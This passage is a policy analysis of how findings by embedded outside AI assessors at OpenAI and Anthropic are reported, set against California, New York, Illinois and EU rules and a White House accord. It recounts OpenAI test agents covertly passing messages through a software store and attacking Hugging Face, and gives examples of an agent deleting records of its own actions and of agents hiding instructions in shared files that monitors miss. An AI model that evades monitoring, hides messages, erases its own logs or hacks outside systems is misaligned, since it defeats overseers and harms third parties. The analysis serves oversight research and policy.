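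Responders could see that something was wrong without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. The internet access in May broke restrictions that OpenAI had set itself. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a software store as a message board and a route through the network, although it was not meant for either use. Someone could reasonably have thought the danger small and let the test continue for another day while they found out more. It is harder to defend restarting the tests on 7 July before the people in charge had learned what their responders knew.

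## Outside assessors inside AI developers: who sees their findings

No outsider is known to have heard about OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its agents' hacking test continue. Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to admit *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer for a period, with access to internal models, data or staff. An assessor might notice an alarming decision in time for it to be reversed, but whether they could get anyone to reverse it depends largely on the terms negotiated with the company.

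### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI companies must slow down so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up, and he offered to let outsiders check what Anthropic was doing. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the assessors would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. As Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

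OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

Both pledges went well beyond normal practice. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that, until recently, companies brought in outside evaluators only shortly before releasing a model. OpenAI described a partial exception in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), saying that outside assessors had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. But an evaluator who receives only a copy of a model cannot see what staff do when a test goes wrong.

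### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord. METR had already helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they know they are being tested. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies AI models' behaviour, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings.

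The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length. The table combines those quotations with press reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misbehaviour in one large training run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
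| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not stated |
| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no other terms stated |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Findings | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Findings, as the work progresses |
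| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Who at OpenAI receives the results | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | OpenAI's researchers, as the "primary audience" |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities, query saved versions of the model, and search the records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors detected. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. A second and broader assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two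 organisations agreeing on its scope.

The restriction on Transluce is the most troubling for anyone who wants findings to reach an outside authority. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss dangerous behaviour in a model used only internally, it cannot tell the public. These are some of the results that outsiders most need, because the July attack began in an internal test. The work proposed for 2027 would come closer to the point where findings tend to stall, because Transluce would learn how test results inform OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. So far, the two organisations have only said they intend to do this work.

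Goodfire has the clearest route to someone inside the company. If its staff find a fault in a training run, they can tell the researchers responsible, who can probably fix it much sooner than if the fault were only reported publicly. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement suits technical faults but would be a poor fit for findings about management. A researcher who learns that an executive has approved a test without monitoring may have no more power to stop it than Goodfire does.

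### What happens to one unfavourable finding

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it or on later models:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
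- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. It will receive training data, test results, records of suspicious behaviour and access to some unreleased models. The agreement limits this access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

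Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an Apollo researcher that an AI agent deleted records of its own actions while helping staff with their code, and that the engineer's team restarted the agent and told nobody. This would contradict the third claim. What Apollo can publish depends on how it learned of the deletion and what else it can find.

If the engineer is on OpenAI's approved list and the agent falls within the agreed scope, Apollo can look for evidence in the company's logs. If the logs confirm the deletion, Apollo has established the finding independently and can publish it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential details, including evidence behind the conclusion, but it cannot remove the finding just because it is embarrassing. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In that respect, its terms are better than those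 for a review of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research carried out in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions.

But the logs might cover a period outside the agreement, or OpenAI might withhold them on security grounds. Apollo would then have only the engineer's account, which it could not publish unless OpenAI provided an *attestation*, a formal statement supporting the information. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could still say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers might learn that Apollo could not determine whether models had misbehaved, without learning that an agent had reportedly deleted its records.

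If an engineer who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a story from the American network NPR. This requirement may deter someone who wants to report a manager's mistake. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and seek official statements about things they have learned informally.

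The attestation rule reasonably aims to stop assessors from publishing hearsay. Thomas Baron, the quality inspector at NASA's contractor, damaged his credibility by repeating hearsay, and an assessor who published rumours would soon do the same. The rule also makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a claim without anyone knowing, because Apollo can disclose a refusal to attest. But OpenAI loses little by refusing if readers cannot tell whether the missing information concerns a trivial bug or a dangerous agent.

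Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for logs, an attestation or approval of redactions, so somebody there would hear about the deletion before the public did. Much also depends on who handles the request. If it went to the team that had restarted the agent, the people being criticised would help decide what outsiders could read. A lawyer might check the wording for trade secrets without asking whether the agent was still running. The terms Apollo has described do not require anyone to pass the finding to an executive who could stop the agent, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

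### Anthropic's programme with Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded assessors will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and speak directly to staff.

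This scope is broader than that of any of OpenAI's four agreements. An assessor who follows decisions could discover that managers had rejected a warning, which no assessor could learn just by testing models. Anthropic also expects assessors to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. But in September it was still working out many of the details, and it noted that no standards existed for what assessors should see or how they should report their findings.

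Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). That would be wise, given that auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so Accenture could lose a lot if the two quarrelled. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*).

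METR, which was also discussing a role at Anthropic, would cover its own costs. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling for assessors to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to rule out payments that depend on the findings, ownership by a frontier AI company, and other significant business with one.

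### The October talks about publication

Amodei had promised assessors the right to publish without editorial control, and OpenAI had said assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, one person said, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

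The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to competitors. One person said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the assessors at work, and barring assessors at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the assessment. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening, and the second rule would make it harder to compare how two companies handle the same problem.

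Protecting secrets is also hard to separate from hiding bad news, because information about how a company trains or monitors a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the danger. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Even if a company promises not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, it could remove one that is also confidential and honestly say that it did so to protect a secret.

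Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators who had worked with it before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models operated. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

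Anthropic's distinction could determine whether findings about the deleted records in the earlier example are published. An established evaluator with an employee's access could investigate the agent and publish its conclusion, subject to redactions. A new firm might have the same evidence but need Anthropic's approval to publish its report. Amodei's pledge should still prevent the company from withholding approval just because the report is damaging, but the new firm would be relying on Anthropic to keep its word. As of September, Anthropic had also not decided who inside the company an assessor would report to.

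New evaluators may well misunderstand a developer's systems, and a wrong report could alarm the public or expose a security weakness. Letting the developer comment before publication would address most of that risk, because the evaluator could correct errors and note any remaining disagreements. Anthropic would need the right to approve reports only for disputes its comments had not resolved, and those are the disputes where outside readers have the greatest interest in hearing the evaluator's view.

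Developers can also influence reports without a contractual right to change them. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

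The assessors stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that, while drafting, editing and redacting, they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. The worry is legitimate, since a harsh report that leads companies to shut everyone out could leave the public knowing less. But it also means that a developer's freedom to invite no one next time can soften a report. An assessor with its own funding avoids the financial pressure but still depends on the company for access.

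### No duty to answer

Neither the publicly described terms of OpenAI's four agreements nor Anthropic's published commitments require the companies to answer a finding by a deadline, explain a refusal or take corrective action. The contracts may include such duties, but neither company has announced any, although doing so would be good publicity.

Amodei compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The assessors will work in a similar position but with less power. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to use their legal powers, but an assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic has no comparable powers. Nor can an assessor withhold money from the company, as NASA could from its contractor when General Phillips demanded a reply.

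Developers sometimes act without being forced to. Outside testers reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring this year, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. When a developer is less cooperative, an assessor's main leverage is publication, which works best when the hazard is not urgent and readers can understand what went wrong. Publication would have done little on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because an assessor reporting at the end of a four-month project would have published long after the agents had reached Hugging Face.

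### Whether the access is good enough

Critics of OpenAI's agreements focus on the gap between Altman's promise and what the assessors received. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She ridiculed the idea of an "employee" who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

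Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had recently worked on safety at OpenAI. According to thezvi, the company had fired three of them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

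The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. An ordinary employee does not need the company's permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may also make the remaining staff more cautious about speaking to an assessor.

OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, while protecting security and confidentiality. It points out that no standards for embedded assessments exist, describes these agreements as a first phase, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo, which wants access equal to an employee's, called its pilot an ambitious first step (UA.News). It also regards OpenAI's permission to explain its terms publicly as essential (TecnoAndroid), and that disclosure gave critics much of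 their material.

The lack of standards is a fair reason for starting small, though standards were just as lacking when Altman made his promise. Confidentiality is a better argument for keeping outsiders off Slack, where they could read about unreleased products, legal disputes and employees' private affairs. OpenAI could address this concern by opening only the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents, under the same redaction rules as other evidence. Assessors would still see less than employees do, but they could notice problems that nobody had thought to tell them about.

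Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". OpenAI's short engagements reduce this danger, but an assessor who leaves after six weeks cannot come back in six months to check whether anyone fixed the fault. Longer placements with regular changes of assessor might be a better compromise.

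The events at OpenAI in the summer suggest which kinds of access would have mattered. Access to training records like METR's might well have revealed the agents' message board in May. An assessor would probably have needed incident records or internal messages to learn that on-call staff had advised continuing the test on 27 June. Only someone entitled to examine management decisions would have had a good reason to ask how executives had answered the two employees who complained about monitoring. None of the four agreements seems to cover that question, and thezvi objects that none includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

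TecnoAndroid reports that many AI safety researchers, including those at Apollo, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, since an observer would have had no release date to meet and might have judged the June alert more severely. But OpenAI's responders had already worked out much of what the agents were doing, and the test went on. An observer who disagreed with them that evening would have needed a direct way to reach someone who could stop the test, and a rule requiring that person to answer.

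## What laws and the White House accord require to be reported, and to whom

As far as the public knows, the agreements covering outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic don't require anyone to respond to a finding. Laws in three American states and the European Union now cover the same companies, and six technology executives signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. The state laws mainly require developers to report harm after it has happened, to agencies that cannot order them to fix the problem. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of directors who can order a fix, but no court or regulator can enforce the accord. European officials have stronger powers, though perhaps not over models that a company uses only internally.

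### Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to *large frontier developers*, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

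A developer that discovers a *critical safety incident* must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat to the public, the deadline is 24 hours, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report need only include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the section of the code published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The developer doesn't have to state what it will do about the problem.

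The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts if a model uses it to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

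New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York kept a shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents.

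The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline could matter a great deal with software. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face.

The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version of the law would have given the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

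Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, most of which also takes effect in January. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). The attorney general, who can sue, therefore doesn't have to wait for another agency to pass on the report.

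California and Illinois also require large developers to send their emergency agencies regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Agencies can learn of a hazard from these summaries before anyone gets hurt, which is rarely possible with incident reports. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so it could leave out bad news, as BP's refining managers did when they omitted three deaths from a summary of their own safety record for the chief executive.

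### What employees can report

SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous channel that some employees can use if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

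The company may not retaliate against these employees for taking such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happened to see an agent escape would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The protection also doesn't cover outside assessors, because they are not employees. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but an assessor who did so might be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

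The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring emailed executives, who replied that the tests had to stay on schedule. If they wrote in 2026 and their jobs qualified, a complaint through the anonymous channel would have required the company to show directors both the complaint and its response. The directors might have backed the executives, but they would have known that someone had objected. Even so, three months is a long time to wait for directors to see a complaint, and the responders who saw the agents cooperating on 27 June had only two weeks.

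Illinois has its own confidential channels and protections (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers Illinois's internal reporting duties stronger than those in the other two states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Audits that developers must buy, and audits they may buy

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page.

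The argument for this is that the other laws leave regulators dependent on documents the developer wrote, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) emphasises. An audit could reveal that a company promised to monitor its internal models and then left out its riskiest tests. But each developer writes its own framework, and a company that promises little is easier to find compliant, so the audits may reward vague frameworks.

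California took another approach in September 2026, with two laws that set rules for AI auditors but do not require developers to have an audit. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, argued that the state could not let the industry "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards, and BSA, a software trade group, welcomed its removal in August.

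According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a registered auditor's report must include the results, measures to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report for ten years. The auditor also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months.

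These rules for writing a report are sensible, but they don't require it to go to anyone who must act on it. The final text of the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does require each verification organisation to report yearly to the state and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not mention any faults at AI companies.

SB 813 also lets these organisations charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to be lenient even without a fee tied to results, because a lenient report helped them keep the client.

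The law may influence developers mainly through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit is relevant but does not settle the case. Mondaq suggests courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. The audit report could also hurt the company if it recorded a fault that managers never fixed. That risk should encourage managers to act on findings, but it might also discourage them from ordering an audit.

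### The European code and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter has a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

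- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, for example to health or property

Unlike California's short form, the European report should cover what the developer has done or plans to do about the incident. Signatories keep updating it until they resolve the incident. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market.

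The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and call on a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

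However, the AI Act was written for products and applies when a developer puts a model on the European market. Its preamble excludes a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code might be essential to its products, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies.

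### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks whether those controls work and makes sure staff deal with any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. The internal team and the auditor or evaluator both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is responsible for making sure the company fixes what they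 find.

As written, this is the best route for a finding in any of the American instruments. It covers any fault in the controls, even if no one has been hurt, and takes the finding to directors who can overrule the chief executive.

The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting or fixing problems. The government does not choose the auditor or the testing method. If a committee ignores a finding, the company does not have to tell anyone outside.

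### The instruments compared

The table leaves out the employee channels, which depend on someone choosing to use them.

| | Who must produce a finding | Who receives it | By when | Must the recipient act? | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. Internal-use summaries: every three months by default | It must review incident reports; it cannot order repairs | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the act |
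| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours | No duty to order repairs | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The developer; from 2028 also an auditor | Incidents: emergency agency and attorney general. Internal-use summaries: emergency agency | Incidents: 72 hours. Audits: yearly | No duty to order repairs | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
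| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer | No deadline | No | No penalty for the developer |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate models | AI Office | Incidents: two to 15 days | It may act but need not | The Commission can demand changes and impose fines |
| White House accord | The internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the board | No deadline | Yes, but only by voluntary commitment | No legal consequence |

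### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose that in March 2028 an auditor at a large developer finds a gap in the company's monitoring. The monitors flag AI agents that try to reach the internet but miss agents that hide instructions for one another in shared files. The company uses the model behind these agents only internally, to write code and run experiments. Nobody has been hurt, and the auditor has no evidence that the agents have attacked anything.

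Under California law, the gap is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The company might mention the gap in its next summary of risks from internal use, which could be almost three months away, if it decides that the gap affects its assessment of catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services would then know about the gap but could not order better monitoring. Developers' frameworks must cover the risk of internal models getting around oversight. If this company's framework promised monitoring that would catch such messages, and someone told the attorney general about the gap, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking that promise.

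A safety employee who heard about the finding could report it through the anonymous channel. It would then reach the directors within three months, even if the manager responsible for the monitors wanted to keep it quiet. The auditor has no right to use that channel.

New York's rules would not require a report either, unless the auditor found signs that the agents had already deceived the company in a dangerous way. New York's 72-hour deadline could then start as soon as the company had reasonable grounds to believe this had happened, while California's might not start until the company was sure. New York's financial services department has broad authority to write rules, so if it received several such reports, it could eventually require better monitoring across the industry.

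Illinois offers the best chance that someone will look for the gap, because the company must have an audit that year. The auditor could record the gap as a failure to comply if the company had promised in its framework to detect cooperation between agents. If it had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the company could argue that it had complied. The attorney general could seek a penalty for a violation, but would still have to read a technical report and recognise which finding mattered.

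Under California's two auditing laws, the finding would exist only if the company had voluntarily hired the auditor. The auditor would have to recommend a remedy in the report, but the company could file the report without acting on it. The state would learn only that the auditor uses sound methods.

The European Commission could demand the audit report and press for changes if the company sold the model in Europe. But the company uses it only internally, so it might argue that the AI Act does not apply. The Commission would also need a reason to ask for the report, because a monitoring gap that has caused no serious incident does not trigger a reporting deadline.

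Under the accord, the auditor would report the gap to the board committee, which could tell the chief executive to stop using the model until engineers repaired the monitors. This could happen within a day or take until the committee's next meeting, or a member might accept management's assurance that the risk was small.

In this example, only people who work for the company or sit on its board could order a change that week. States might later use their laws to punish the company for breaking a promise or hiding an incident. That prospect should make managers more careful, but a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a new model.

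### Developers' objections

Companies complain most often about having to satisfy many governments at once. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws but also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

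Incident reporting involves only modest duplication across states. New York requires the same four pieces of information as California, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so one form could serve both. A developer that sent it to every state within 72 hours would meet all the ordinary deadlines. Audits could become a bigger burden if each state required its own, but SB 813 directs officials to accept work done for similar requirements wherever practicable.

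Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That objection is reasonable for broad AI laws, but it is weak against rules that apply only to companies building the largest models, especially an audit requirement that starts at $500 million in revenue.

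BSA also thinks that companies can manage risk through impact assessments and internal programmes, without the problems that outside audits create. An internal team knows the systems better and can start sooner, but OpenAI's internal programme did not monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

A stronger objection to required reporting is that the reports could do harm if they leaked. A report explaining which behaviour a company's monitors miss would help a competitor, and would help someone trying to misuse the model even more. A state emergency agency may also be easier to hack than the developer. Lawmakers have responded by keeping reports confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure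 Law* (2025). The state can still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies.

Confidentiality protects the reports but makes it harder to tell whether anyone acts on them, because journalists cannot obtain a report and ask what the agency did with it. The state could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports it received and how many of the faults developers had fixed, without describing the faults. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires a yearly, anonymized public summary of incidents, but not a count of repairs.

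### Proposals that could change the rules

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from the experts he had convened. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

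The legislature would have to enact these ideas. State standards would help the auditor in the example more than the shutdown power would. If the state set a fixed rule on what monitors must detect, the gap would be a violation whatever the company had promised. A shutdown order would probably have to wait until the gap became an emergency.

Congress could also override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new audit, incident-reporting and risk-disclosure requirements on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November,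 but Trump, who opposes new AI regulation, remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A Justice Department task force has also been under orders since December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed catastrophes would have to report it to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would no longer depend on the developer to pass on the finding. It could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if a catastrophe that met the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in California's SB 53 was foreseeable in the near term.

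The draft would also override some state laws on audits and incident reports, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a hasty or political order but slow down an urgent one. The auditor in the example would face a harder problem in deciding whether the monitoring gap was an imminent risk, because the evidence of how close the danger is would have come from the alerts that the monitors failed to raise.

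## Duties to reply, and proposals for routing AI audit findings

The state AI laws set deadlines for developers to report incidents, but not to answer auditors. US transport law has had a deadline for answering safety recommendations for decades. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires a formal written reply within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none of it. An acceptance must include a proposed timetable, and a refusal must include detailed reasons. The board publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database.

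For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year, listing refusals and explaining any missed dates from earlier timetables. This is useful because the easiest way to reply to a recommendation is to promise to act on it later.

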